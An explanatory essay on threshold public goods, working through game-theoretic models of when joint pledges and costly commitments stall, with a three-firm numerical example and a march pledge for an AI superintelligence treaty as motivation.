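# Threshold public goods with sequential commitment: why joint pledges stall before enough parties have joined

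## The basic problem: a shared goal that needs a minimum number of participants

A threshold public good is a benefit that everyone in a group receives, but only once a minimum number of members have contributed to it. Examples include a demonstration that politicians notice only above a certain size and an environmental agreement that works only if enough countries join. Because people who don't contribute also receive the benefit, each member is tempted to leave the effort to others, while those who do contribute risk finding that too few others have joined them. A government can compel its citizens to contribute, but competing firms and sovereign states often have no higher authority that could compel them.

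A current example is *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Visitors can pledge to march in Washington DC for an international treaty banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than any human. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, at which point the organisers will name a date. Otherwise they will turn to other strategies, because they think a small march can "send the wrong message". At the end of May 2026, the page's counter showed 1,056 pledges.

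Not everyone agrees that a march works this way. In the comments on *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, a post in which the page's designer asked for signatures, one person said they would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. Another thought that a march of 10,000 would lead to one of 15,000 the next time. If so, the benefit grows gradually, and the threshold is partly the organisers' choice.

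Pledges can stall even when the threshold is low. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign for parents to delay giving their children smartphones, activates its pledge once ten families in the same grade at a school have signed. By December 2025 it had more than 130,000 pledges, but the campaign said thousands of schools were still a few signatures short (a loose figure from an appeal for more signatures).

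If a group has n members and m of them must join, its *participation threshold* is m of n. Each member who joins bears a *private cost*, which for the marcher might be a flight and two days' leave. Members know their own costs but only the distribution from which the others' costs are drawn. *Free riding* means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. A member is *pivotal* when their decision to join determines whether the group meets the threshold, which happens when exactly m − 1 of the others have joined. Once 100,000 others have pledged to march, one more marcher is not pivotal in this sense, although MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assures those who pledge that "your presence will count" because the march will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too.

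A person who signs the march pledge loses nothing if too few others sign, but many steps that require a sacrifice lack this protection. For example, a firm that halts a project loses months of work whether or not its rivals halt theirs. Such a step is a *sunk commitment*, meaning that the firm takes the loss when it acts and recovers nothing if the goal fails.

### One decision, made once

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, set out the game from which most later work starts. Each member chooses whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good if and only if enough members contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed the game with and without refunds when the group falls short. Members choose at the same time and all have the same cost, which everyone knows, as Nöldeke and Peña (2020) explain in *Group size and collective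 action in a binary contribution game*, which restates the version without refunds. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study the same kind of game with private costs, which is closer to most real cases because a company seldom knows what a halt would cost its rival.

The reasoning in all these versions turns on the pivotal member. If too few others join, a member that contributes has wasted its money. If enough others join without it, the contribution was superfluous. Joining pays only in the case between, so a member with benefit v and cost c joins when

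v × (chance that exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 members join) > c.

The left side is the same for every member, whatever its own cost. Members therefore join if their costs are below a single *cutoff* and stay out if their costs are above it. In equilibrium, where no member would gain by changing its choice alone, the cutoff must equal v times the chance of being pivotal. That chance itself depends on the cutoff, because the cutoff determines how likely each member is to join.

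Three firms are enough to see this at work. Suppose that two of them must take a costly precaution for any good to come of it. Success is worth 0.8 to each of the three, including a firm that took no part, and each firm's private cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They decide once, simultaneously, and the cost is sunk. A firm with cost c then faces these payoffs:

| Other firms that join | Payoff if it joins | Payoff if it stays out | Gain from joining |
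|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −c | 0 | −c |
| One | 0.8 − c | 0 | 0.8 − c |
| Both | 0.8 − c | 0.8 | −c |

Now let c stand for the cutoff. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a firm joins with probability c, and the chance that exactly one of the other two joins is 2c(1 − c). A firm whose cost lies right at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

0.8 × 2c(1 − c) = c.

Dividing both sides by c leaves 1.6(1 − c) = 1, so c = 0.375. The group succeeds if at least two of the three firms join, which happens with probability 3c²(1 − c) + c³ = 0.316. In 44% of draws the group is one firm short, and the only firm that joined pays and gets nothing for it. In the remaining 24%, no firm joins.

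Dividing by c discarded a second solution, c = 0. If every firm is sure that the other two will stay out, no firm can be pivotal, so even a firm with almost no cost should stay out. Battaglini and Palfrey note that this equilibrium exists whenever the group needs more than one member to act. In the three-firm case it is unstable because some firms have costs near zero. If each firm thinks that each of the others will join with a probability of 1%, joining is worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.016, so 1.6% of firms would join. That is more than the firms expected, and if expectations keep adjusting this way, they rise until they reach 37.5%.

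So 31.6% is the best the firms can do if they cannot communicate and all follow the same rule. Battaglini and Palfrey consider only such symmetric equilibria because, they argue, giving members different roles already takes some organisation. Their model also leaves out people who march because they enjoy it or feel they ought to, and the two economists acknowledge that existing theories of free riding have trouble explaining how many people take part.

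### Why a willing firm stays out

A firm with a cost of 0.5 would pay that much for a benefit of 0.8, but it stays out because its expected benefit from joining is only 0.375. If the other two firms use the equilibrium cutoff, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them joins, which would make this firm pivotal. There is a 14% chance that both join and it can free ride, and a 39% chance that neither joins and its payment would be wasted. Both possibilities discourage it from joining, though a wasted payment is nearly three times as likely as a free ride.

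If the example is changed so that one firm's action is enough, fear no longer deters firms, because any firm that joins is certain to get the good. Only free riding remains, and the problem becomes the volunteer's dilemma. The cutoff solves 0.8(1 − c)² = c, which gives about 0.344, and the group succeeds 72% of the time. This is far better than the 32% in the original example, but still well short of the more than 99% of draws in which at least one firm has a cost below the benefit of 0.8.

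Free riding can instead be removed by appointing two of the firms in advance and telling the third to stay out. Each appointed firm then knows that the goal fails without it. But with private costs, the only equilibrium is the one in which neither firm joins, even though both have costs below 0.8 in 64% of draws. A firm never joins at a cost above 0.8, so each appointed firm can count on its partner with a probability of at most 0.8. Joining is therefore worth at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a firm with a cost above 0.64 stays out. The partner then joins with a probability of at most 0.64, so joining is worth at most 0.512, and this limit keeps falling by a fifth at each step toward zero. The third firm could free ride, but it also made joining less risky because it could take the place of a firm that stayed out.

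What drives this collapse is ignorance of the other firm's cost, a reason to hold back in its own right. If all three costs were 0.3 and everyone knew it, the appointed pair would have no such worry. Each would pay 0.3 for 0.8, the third would enjoy its free ride, and nobody would want to change course. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it is always an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number of members to contribute, with or without refunds. (Nobody joining is an equilibrium as well, so knowledge of the costs permits success without guaranteeing it.)

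Knowing the costs helps much less if the firms cannot settle who is to act. Each must then join at random with the same probability p, and at a known cost of 0.3 the condition 0.8 × 2p(1 − p) = 0.3 has two solutions, 25% and 75%. Nöldeke and Peña point out that under the usual models of gradual adjustment only the higher solution and zero are stable. The lower solution is a tipping point. A group that starts above it moves up to 75%, where it succeeds 84% of the time, while a group that starts below it falls to zero. At a known cost of 0.5, the average in the example, no such solution exists because joining is never worth more than 0.4. Firms with differing private costs at least have a way to sort themselves, because those with low costs join.

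### How often the firms could succeed

A success rate of 32% means little without a measure of what was possible. A firm with a cost above 0.8 loses by joining even when its step decides the outcome. Battaglini and Palfrey show that no scheme can bring in such a member if it leaves members free to refuse and moves no money between them, however cleverly it lets them communicate. Success therefore requires at least two firms with costs below 0.8, and the chance of that is

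3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

The benchmark for any voluntary scheme among the three firms is therefore 89.6%. In 58% of draws, the group fails even though at least two firms would each have gained from a success they had helped pay for. The benchmark is a ceiling that a voluntary scheme may be unable to reach, because a firm with a cost of 0.7 has good reason to claim that its cost is 0.9 and let the others go ahead.

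Compulsion would raise the ceiling to 100%. An authority could draw two firms by lot and order them to act. Every firm would accept the lottery beforehand, because even a firm with a cost of 1 would expect to pay only two thirds of it, about 0.67, for a certain benefit of 0.8. But once drawn, a firm with a cost of 0.9 would rather break its word, and Battaglini and Palfrey criticise earlier work on the design of such schemes for assuming that this problem does not arise. Refunds address a different problem, the fear of paying for nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunds raise the expected number of contributors when members join at random.

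### When firms can wait and watch

Members of real groups rarely all decide at the same time, so early signatures give information to everyone who decides later. When the march page had 711 signatures, its designer wrote that the most important goal was to pass 1,000, which the designer saw as the lowest number at which onlookers might start to believe in the march and sign up themselves.

At first, a second round seems to offer the three firms almost pure gain. In 44% of draws, one firm joins alone. If the other two could see this and decide again, each would know that one more firm would complete the pair, and in about nine out of ten of these draws at least one of them has a cost below 0.8. A second round therefore seems able to close much of the gap between 32% and 89.6%.

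But the firms would expect the second round. A firm with a cost of 0.3, which would join if it had only one chance, can now wait a round in the hope that the other two will join. The more firms reason this way, the fewer join at the start. If nobody joins in a round, each firm learns that the others' costs are probably higher than it had thought, which makes going first less attractive. Joining can then stop for good while two firms with costs below 0.8 are still waiting for each other.

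## How joining starts and then stops when costs are private

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, show that a group with unlimited time and enough members who would gain from success is certain to reach its threshold eventually if it needs only one volunteer, but not if it needs more. Their proof covers groups of any size above two. Palfrey's homepage lists the latest version, from September 2025, as a working paper, so it has probably not yet passed peer review.

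### The game in rounds

As before, a group of n members needs m of them to join, and each has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1 that never changes. In each round, the members who have not joined decide simultaneously whether to join. Everyone sees who has joined, and nobody can withdraw. Members pay their cost in the round they join. Rounds continue until m members have joined, and then all n members receive the benefit v.

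A benefit is worth less the later it comes. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives one round later. With δ = 0.5, a benefit of 0.8 is worth 0.4 today if it arrives in the next round and 0.2 if it arrives in the round after that. Later costs shrink in the same way. Waiting has no cost of its own, so a member gets exactly zero if it never joins and the group never succeeds. The single decision in the previous section is the extreme case, δ = 0, in which later benefits are worth nothing.

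Battaglini and Palfrey study equilibria in which all members follow the same rule and draw correct conclusions from what they see. The rule is always a cost cutoff for each round, as it was when members decided only once. A member that joins now pays its full cost c, while one that plans to join later pays at most δc in today's terms and perhaps nothing. Waiting therefore saves members with higher costs more. If a member with a certain cost is indifferent between joining and waiting, those with higher costs prefer to wait and those with lower costs prefer to join.

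Because of the cutoffs, members learn something when nobody joins. Suppose the first cutoff is 0.3 and the round passes in silence. Everyone now knows that no member has a cost below 0.3. If costs were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 at the start, they are now equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 1. More generally, let F(c) be the chance at the outset that a member's cost is below c, and let l be the lowest cost that is still possible. The chance that a member who is still out has a cost below c is then

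(F(c) − F(l)) / (1 − F(l)).

After each round, l rises to that round's cutoff, so members expect higher costs among the parties that have not joined. They may still become more optimistic about success, because each new member reduces the number still needed.

### When one volunteer is enough

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed the waiting game in continuous time for a group that needs one volunteer. Everyone holds out, hoping somebody else will act, and the member with the lowest cost gives in first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Battaglini and Palfrey solve the same problem with time divided into rounds.

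Consider a member whose cost c is exactly at the cutoff. If it joins now, it gets v − c for certain. If it waits, there is some chance q that none of the others joins in this round either. In that case it will join in the next round, when the cutoff will have risen above its cost, and this is worth δ(v − c) today. With probability 1 − q somebody else joins, and the member gets v for nothing. Since it is indifferent between joining and waiting,

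v − c = (1 − q)v + qδ(v − c).

Rearranging the terms makes the trade-off easier to see:

(1 − q)c = q(1 − δ)(v − c).

The left side is the expected saving from waiting, which is the member's cost times the chance that somebody else steps in. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, which is the part of the net benefit that one round of delay destroys, times the chance q that nobody steps in. The value of q depends on the cutoff. If r other members are still out, each stays out with probability (1 − F(c)) / (1 − F(l)), and q is this probability raised to the power r. Exactly one cutoff solves the equation in each round.

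The same equation implies that someone always provides the good eventually if any member is willing to. Suppose the cutoffs stopped rising at some level below v. Nobody would join from then on, so q would be 1, and the equation would fail because its left side would be zero and its right side positive. A member with a cost just above that level would gain v − c by acting, and would have no reason to wait because no one else would act. The cutoffs therefore keep rising toward v, and after a finite number of rounds they pass the cost of any willing member.

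In the variant of the three-firm example in which one firm's action is enough, with δ = 0.5, the equation gives these results:

| Round | Cutoff | Chance that the group has succeeded by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 90% |
| Eventually | approaches 0.80 | 99.2% |

When the firms had only one chance, the cutoff was 0.344 and they succeeded 72% of the time. The option of waiting makes them more hesitant in the first round, but by the end of the second they fail in only 0.8% of draws, those in which no firm has a cost below 0.8. There is still waste, since the good often comes late, and in 19% of draws two or three firms pay in the first round for something that one of them could have provided.

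### When the first to join cannot finish the job

For larger thresholds, Battaglini and Palfrey work backwards. When a group is one member short, the members who have not yet joined are in the waiting game just described. Solving that game gives the payoff a member who has already joined can expect. They use this payoff to find the cutoffs for a group that is two members short, then three, and so on up to m.

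Let Q be the expected benefit of a member that has already paid. It depends on how many members are still missing and on l, the lowest cost that is still possible. Now take a group that is at least two members short, and suppose that nobody expects anyone else to join in this round. A member that joined anyway would pay its cost now and start the next round in a group with one fewer member missing. Its step would be worth δQ to it. The member with the most reason to try is one whose cost is as low as l, and even this member stays out if

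l ≥ δQ.

The stall condition is that the lowest remaining cost is at least as large as the discounted value of having joined alone. If it holds and everyone stays out, the members learn nothing, because no member would have joined whatever its cost. They begin the next round, and every round after it, with the same beliefs and the same reasons to wait. In Battaglini and Palfrey's equilibria, once the cutoff fails to rise in one round, it never rises again.

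The condition for joining to stop is much harder to meet when the group is only one member short. The next member to join completes the group and receives v immediately, so v replaces δQ in the condition. Joining then stops only if l ≥ v, when no willing member is left. When two or more members are missing, a member that goes first relies on the others to be both willing and quick, and they have the same incentive to wait as the volunteers above.

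When the stall condition holds, joining can stop, but it doesn't always have to. Several members might join together if each expects the others to, so the model can have more than one equilibrium. If the condition fails, joining must continue, because a member with the lowest possible cost would gain by joining alone.

### Three firms with time to wait

In the running example, two of the three firms must act and δ = 0.5. Solving Battaglini and Palfrey's conditions numerically gives a first cutoff of 0.351, slightly below the 0.375 that applied when the firms decided only once.

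To see where this comes from, start with what happens if one firm joins alone in the first round. The other two now know that each other's costs are above 0.351, and each would like the other to be the one that completes the pair. Their cutoff is 0.50 in the second round, 0.58 in the third and 0.63 in the fourth, and it continues to climb toward 0.80. If l is the last cutoff and c′ the next one, each of them stays out of the coming round with probability q = (1 − c′)/(1 − l). The firm that has already joined needs only one of them, so its expected benefit is

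Q(l) = 0.8(1 − q²) + 0.5q²Q(c′).

A party that joins alone in the first round has a 41% chance of getting a partner in the second. If no one else joins, the chance falls to 29% in the third round and 22% in the fourth. Adding up all the later rounds gives Q = 0.42 at the start of the second round, which is worth 0.21 in the first.

A firm with a cost of exactly 0.351 therefore faces these prospects in the first round:

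| Other firms that join in the first round | Chance | Expected benefit if it joins, before its cost | Expected payoff if it waits | Gain from joining, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| One | 46% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Both | 12% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The 0.22 is what the firm gets by completing the pair one round later, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.351). Weighting the last column by the chances gives 0.351, which equals the firm's cost, as it must at the cutoff. In symbols, the cutoff solves

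c = 0.5Q(c)(1 − c)² + [0.8 − 0.5(0.8 − c)] × 2c(1 − c).

Two payoffs differ from those in the single decision. A firm that joins alone now has a prospect worth 0.21 instead of losing its whole cost, which encourages joining. A firm that stays out while one other joins used to get nothing, but it can now still complete the pair, which is worth 0.22, and this discourages joining. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the cutoff hardly moves.

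The outcomes change much more than the cutoff:

| Firms that join in the first round | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 28.4% | Immediate success |
| One | 44.3% | Later success in 40.1% of all draws; in the other 4.2% neither remaining firm is willing |
| None | 27.3% | No firm ever joins |

The firms succeed in 68.5% of draws, more than twice the 31.6% with a single decision. Nearly all of the gain comes from draws in which one firm joins first and another eventually completes the pair. Every firm is better off on average, whatever its cost. A firm with a cost close to zero can expect a payoff of 0.55 instead of 0.49, and a firm that would never join can expect 0.16 instead of 0.11.

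That still leaves a gap of 21.1 percentage points below the benchmark of 89.6%, the chance that at least two firms have costs below 0.8. The whole gap comes from draws in which no firm joins in the first round. After such a round, the lowest possible cost is 0.351 and joining alone is worth 0.21, so the stall condition holds, as it would at any lowest cost above about 0.24. The firms also cannot restart by moving together, because at every possible cutoff above 0.351 the expected benefit of joining is smaller than the cost. A firm with a cost of 0.35 would have joined in the first round mainly because of the 46% chance that exactly one other firm would join at the same moment. Only firms with costs below 0.351 would have joined then, and since no firm did, there are none.

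The firms give up although they have no good reason to think the others are unwilling. Each firm had a 20% chance of having a cost above 0.8 before the first round, and this rises to 31% after a silent round. A firm with a cost of 0.4 can still be 90% sure that at least one of the other two is willing, and at least two of the three are willing in 77% of the silent draws. If any willing partner joined promptly in the second round, a firm that had gone first could expect a benefit of 0.72 at that point. But the other two would each wait for the other to act, which reduces the expected benefit to 0.42, or 0.21 after discounting by one round.

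Patience helps a firm that goes first, because it minds the delay less, but the other two also mind the delay less and so take longer to respond. With a discount factor of 0.9, the success rate rises only to about 71%, and the firms still fail in about 18% of draws in which two of them are willing. At that discount factor, a firm with a cost above about 0.38 never joins while the others stay silent, however long the silence lasts.

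### Why success is always possible and never assured

The pattern in this example holds more generally. Theorem 3 in Battaglini and Palfrey applies to any group of at least three members that needs more than one of them, but not all, to join, at any discount factor below 1. It assumes that v is below the highest possible cost, so some members may be unwilling to join. In every equilibrium, the group has a positive chance of succeeding and a positive chance of stopping permanently while some willing members have not joined.

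A group that starts m members short always has some chance of succeeding at once. When a group is one member short, members with low costs join, so a member that has already paid has a real prospect of the benefit. In a group that is two members short and has not yet learned anything about costs, it cannot be an equilibrium for everyone to stay out, because a member with a cost close enough to zero could gain by joining alone and leaving the group one short. The first cutoff, below which members join, must therefore be above zero. The same argument applies to a group that is three members short, then four, and so on up to m, so there is always some chance that m members have costs below the first cutoff and join immediately.

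Sequential commitment removes one problem of the single decision, the equilibrium in which nobody joins. When other members can still respond, one member's contribution may lead them to contribute too.

Joining can halt because, if nobody joins round after round, the cutoffs must stop at some level below v or creep toward one without passing it. Suppose instead that they climbed all the way to v, as they do when one volunteer is enough. As they approached v, their steps would get smaller, and the chance that anyone joined in a given round would shrink to zero. A member at the cutoff would then expect to join alone and to depend on at least one other member joining later. But everyone still out would have a cost close to v or above it, almost certainly above it, and members with costs above v never join. The value of having joined would therefore fall toward zero while the cost of joining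 rose toward v, and no member would join on those terms.

Members with costs between that level and v would gain if they joined and the project succeeded, but they never join as long as no one else does. There is always some chance that every member has a cost in this range, in which case no one ever joins.

Suppose the three firms have learned that all their costs are above 0.6. Half of the range from 0.6 to 1 lies above 0.8, so each firm has an even chance of being unwilling. The chance that at least one of a firm's two possible partners is willing is therefore 75%. Even if a willing partner always joined immediately, a firm that went first could expect at most 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is less than its cost. No firm would join after that point, however patient they all were.

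Battaglini and Palfrey compare their result with the highest success rate possible without compulsion, which they write as 1 − [1 − F(v)]ⁿ. This is the chance that at least one member has a cost below v, so it is correct when one volunteer is enough. For a larger threshold m, the benchmark should be the chance that at least m members have costs below v, which lowers it from 99.2% to 89.6% in the three-firm example. Their proof that success is possible has the same error, and should use the chance that at least m members fall below the first cutoff. Neither correction affects the theorem, because joining still stops before some of the members counted in the lower benchmark have joined.

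The theorem does not show how likely a halt is. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that the equations are too complicated to solve even for moderately sized groups, because each cutoff depends on the whole history of joining and there may be several equilibria. The 21% in the example is therefore only an illustration and would change with different costs or benefits.

### Telling a stall from a delay

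Earlier research on contributions over time mostly assumed that members knew each other's costs and benefits. According to Battaglini and Palfrey, its main lesson was that groups tend to finish their projects, but later than they should. The three-firm example has both delay and stalling, and delay does more harm. A success is worth half as much to the firms with each round that passes, so their 68.5% success rate is worth only as much as immediate success in 40% of draws. Delay therefore loses the equivalent of about 28 percentage points, compared with 21 for the stall.

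Slow progress is therefore weak evidence of a stall. Battaglini and Palfrey mention the 1992 climate convention, which countries kept joining even though they took an average of 810 days to ratify it. More than a year passed before a quarter of them had ratified it, and more than two years before half had.

An outsider who sees only a count that has stopped moving cannot easily tell whether joining is delayed or has ended. In the example, if one firm joins in the first round, there is a 59% chance that nobody joins in the second. That group needs only more time, because the next firm to join completes the pair. The cutoff keeps rising, and a willing partner will eventually join. If nobody joins in the first round, however, the next firm to join would still need a partner. Nobody will then join later unless something outside the game changes the firms' costs, the benefit or what they believe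 about each other.

Several assumptions work together to produce the stall, and removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

If the members knew each other's costs, a round in which nobody joined could not make them doubt that enough of them were willing. They might still put off joining, but they would know that they were only delaying. When costs are private, they cannot tell whether the others are waiting for a free ride or would lose by joining, and they have to consider both possibilities when deciding whether to go first.

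The stall also requires the cost of joining to be sunk. If firms paid only when the group succeeded, a firm with a cost of 0.4 could join after a silent first round, gain 0.4 if a partner eventually followed, and lose nothing otherwise. Permanent silence therefore could not be an equilibrium as long as willing firms remained. The firms would still have a reason to wait for each other, and success might come late.

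The proof also relies on the possibility that some members will never be willing to join. After enough time without anyone joining, nearly all the members still out are likely to be unwilling, which drives the value of joining toward zero. If the benefit were above the highest possible cost, everyone would know that any member would join if the outcome depended on it. Battaglini and Palfrey find that joining can still halt in that case unless the benefit exceeds the highest cost by a sufficient margin.

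Members in this model can wait forever with no direct penalty. In the usual war of attrition, players are penalized for every round they hold out, or can leave with a fixed payoff, so nobody holds out forever. Battaglini and Palfrey contrast their result with a 1999 model by Bulow and Klemperer, in which several players must give in, each is penalized for remaining in the contest, and the outcome is always efficient. Battaglini and Palfrey think such a penalty would be out of place in their model because members already lose from procrastination when the benefit is delayed. That is reasonable for a petition or a fund drive, but less so for environmental problems, where the damage may grow while everyone waits. For these, they offer an extension in which the penalty for inaction grows over time.

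Battaglini and Palfrey report that their description of the equilibrium also holds for groups without a sharp threshold, where the chance of success rises with the number of members that join. This is closer to how one commenter on the march pledge thought about the problem. Members of such a group don't know exactly how many others they need, but they still have to decide whether to join before enough others have.

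## What group size, stakes and deadlines change

A larger group contains more members with very low costs, but each member is less likely to be decisive. Battaglini and Palfrey show which effect dominates when the group size n and the required number m grow together. If m grows more slowly than n to the power 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the group almost certainly succeeds in the first round, and only members with costs close to zero contribute. If m grows faster, every member's expected payoff shrinks to zero in every equilibrium. A rule that a fixed share of the group must join, even 1%, therefore leads to failure once the group is large enough, because m then grows in proportion to n.

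### Where the 2/3 comes from

Suppose that costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that everyone decides once. With a cutoff of c, about nc members join, so the group needs a cutoff of roughly m/n. A member at the cutoff pays c and gets v times the chance of being pivotal. That chance is highest when the expected number of joiners is close to m. Even then it is only about 1/√(2πm), because the actual number varies by about √m in either direction. Success therefore requires, roughly,

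m/n ≤ v/√(2πm).

Solving for m gives m ≤ (v/√(2π))^(2/3) × n^(2/3). With the benefit of 0.8 from the three-firm example, this is about 0.47 × n^(2/3). The following table applies the same calculation to larger groups:

| Members who must join | Group size | Cutoff needed | Most that joining can be worth | Best outcome of a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 82% chance of success |
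| 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.034 | Nobody joins |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 98% chance of success |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 | Nobody joins |
| 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.002 | Nobody joins |

A group of a thousand can manage a 3% requirement, but a group of a million has almost no chance of meeting one. Between the rows with 100 of 1,000 and 10,000 of 1,000,000, the required number grows at exactly the critical rate. It becomes a hundred times larger while the group becomes a thousand times larger, so the required share falls from 10% to 1%. Both groups fail here because joining is worth at most a third of what it would have to be, but both could succeed with a larger benefit or more low-cost members.

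The rule therefore cannot be used to predict whether a particular group will succeed. It describes what happens as group size grows without limit, and a single group size and required number are consistent with both slow and fast growth in the required number. Slow growth does not guarantee success either. Battaglini and Palfrey note that if the rounds are far enough apart, equilibria with almost no chance of success exist at any group size, even when the required number stays constant.

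The rule also depends on having enough members with costs near zero. If nobody's cost were below 0.1 and the benefit were 0.8, a large group that decided once could not succeed if more than about ten members had to act, because the benefit multiplied by a member's chance of being pivotal would be less than even the lowest cost.

Adding more rounds changes the constant but not the exponent. If a member holds back when the group is exactly one short, they can still complete it in the next round, so the benefit of joining at once is only v − δ(v − c), or (1 − δ)v + δc, instead of v. With δ = 0.5, the benefit is roughly halved.

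Battaglini and Palfrey show that later rounds cannot rescue a group whose requirement grows too fast. They imagine a mediator who asks all members for their costs and simulates the rounds. After each round that falls short, the mediator stops with probability 1 − δ, which lowers the chance of success by as much as delay would have lowered its value. The mediator then asks everyone who would have joined by that point to do so. Members have no reason to lie or refuse, and their expected payoffs are the same as in the original game. Therefore, no equilibrium with many rounds can beat the best one-off scheme that gives members no reason to lie or refuse.

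In their article on organised groups, Battaglini and Palfrey found that a simple scheme works almost as well as the best one in large groups. The organiser asks for volunteers, draws exactly m of them by lot, and cancels the project if fewer than m volunteer. Members bear no cost if the project is cancelled, yet the critical rate is still n^(2/3). If nc members volunteer, each has a chance of about m/(nc) of being drawn, and so an expected cost of about m/n. Volunteering is still worth at most v/√(2πm). This maximum benefit and the expected cost are the two sides of the condition above.

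Organising helps groups of limited size. In a group that decides once without an organiser, the chance of success drops to zero beyond a certain size if the threshold grows too fast with the size of the group. With the lottery, the chance declines slowly and never reaches zero, and Battaglini and Palfrey think the scheme can work for groups of thousands.

### Groups of five or ten

The 2/3 rule does not apply to a group of ten, but the sudden drop to zero does. If costs are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, the benefit is 0.8 and everyone decides once, the best equilibria are as follows:

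| Group size | Members who must join | Cutoff | Chance of success | Chance that enough members are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.32 | 52% | 99% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 94% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.22 | 68% | over 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.24 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0% | over 99% |

Requiring one more member can thus turn a reasonable chance into none. When two members must act, a small expectation that others will join is enough to get joining started, as in the three-firm example. But when three must act, a member is pivotal only if two others join, which is very unlikely if each rarely does. Joining is therefore fragile even in a group of ten that needs three. Its members reach the 24% cutoff only if they start out believing that each of the others has at least a 5% chance of joining. If they start with a lower expectation, it falls to zero.

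This trap disappears when time is unlimited, because the first cutoff is then always above zero. A group of five that needs three members to join therefore has some chance of success, though joining can still stall.

### Deadlines

A deadline might reduce procrastination, since members who cannot put off their decision forever have less to gain from waiting. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (American Journal of Political Science, 2025) gives this idea some support. In its model, citizens who expect a protest tomorrow have less reason to protest today, so more opportunities to protest can leave them worse off.

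Battaglini and Palfrey reach the opposite conclusion for large groups. If a fixed share of the group must join, then for any deadline there is a group size beyond which nobody joins, not even members with almost no cost. To reach m members in T rounds, at least m/T must join in the same round. That is also a fixed share of the group, so members with costs well above zero must be willing to join in that round. But as the group grows, the chance that one member decides the outcome shrinks toward zero and eventually becomes too small to justify such a cost. Without a deadline, a member with a cost near zero can still join early and hope that others will follow over many rounds.

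In small groups, the effect of a deadline depends on the parameters. If the three firms with δ = 0.5 have only two rounds, the first cutoff stays at 0.35. When one firm joins alone, the chance that a partner joins in the second round rises from 41% to 52%, because there is no third round to wait for. The overall chance of success falls from 68.5% to 51%, because partners who would have joined later no longer can. But the successes come sooner, so their discounted value is the same as with unlimited time, equal to immediate success in 40% of draws. The deadline therefore leaves these firms no worse off on average, but it is worse for anyone who cares only about whether the goal is eventually reached.

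When three of five firms must act, a one-round deadline means certain failure. Adding a second round raises the success rate to 17% in the best equilibrium, where a firm commits in the first round if its cost is below about 0.12. If one low-cost firm goes first, only two of the other four need to follow.

### Higher stakes and named members

Joining can stall even when the benefit, v, is above 1, the highest possible cost. According to Battaglini and Palfrey, when a group is two members short and all remaining costs are above v/2, a member who goes first can expect at most v − l from the others' later response, where l is the lowest remaining cost. This is less than the cost of joining. They conclude that success can be certain only if the benefit is at least twice the highest possible cost, whatever the group size and however patient its members. Even that may not be enough, and the benefit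 required for certainty rises without limit as the rounds get further apart.

For small, patient groups, a factor of two is slightly too strict. A member who has already paid has one more potential helper than the lowest-cost member still out, because that member may also join. The proof ignores this advantage and treats the member who has paid as no better off. For the three firms with a benefit of 1.9 and a discount factor of 0.9, there is a 16% chance in each round that at least one of the two remaining firms joins, even if both have costs close to 1. Going first is then worth about 1.12, which is more than any possible cost, so these firms never stall. The correction is negligible when many members are still out. Impatience raises the required benefit, to about 2.5 for the three firms if their discount factor is 0.5.

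Naming the members who are to act achieves much more at lower stakes. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that if the benefit is at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which exactly m named members join immediately, whatever their costs, while the others free ride. Each named member knows that the goal will fail unless it joins and that the other named members also gain by joining. This holds whether the group has three members or a thousand. When the benefit was only 0.8, the same arrangement failed for the three firms because each named firm had to worry that its partner's cost was too high.

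The difficulty is agreeing on which firms to name. A named firm with a cost of 0.95 gains only 0.05 from a benefit of 1, while an unnamed firm gains the full 1. Every firm therefore wants others to be named, so the group needs an accepted way to choose.

### When nobody knows how many members are needed

Many groups do not know their exact threshold. In Battaglini and Palfrey's version of this case, success is impossible below one number of members, certain at or above a higher number, and possible in between. The 2/3 rule still holds if both numbers grow at the same rate as m. A group whose requirement grows slowly enough would succeed even if it always needed the higher number and the benefit were reduced to reflect the uncertainty, while one whose requirement grows too fast would fail even if the lower number were always enough.

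When members of a smaller group don't know the threshold, a higher cost of joining can increase the number who join, as Mutluer (2024) shows in *Leading by Example Among Equals*. Unlike in Battaglini and Palfrey's model, all members have the same cost, which everyone knows, and they decide one after another in random order, with only one chance to join. They also see all earlier decisions and learn immediately when the movement has reached its goal. If it grows without succeeding, the remaining members conclude that it needs more people than they had thought.

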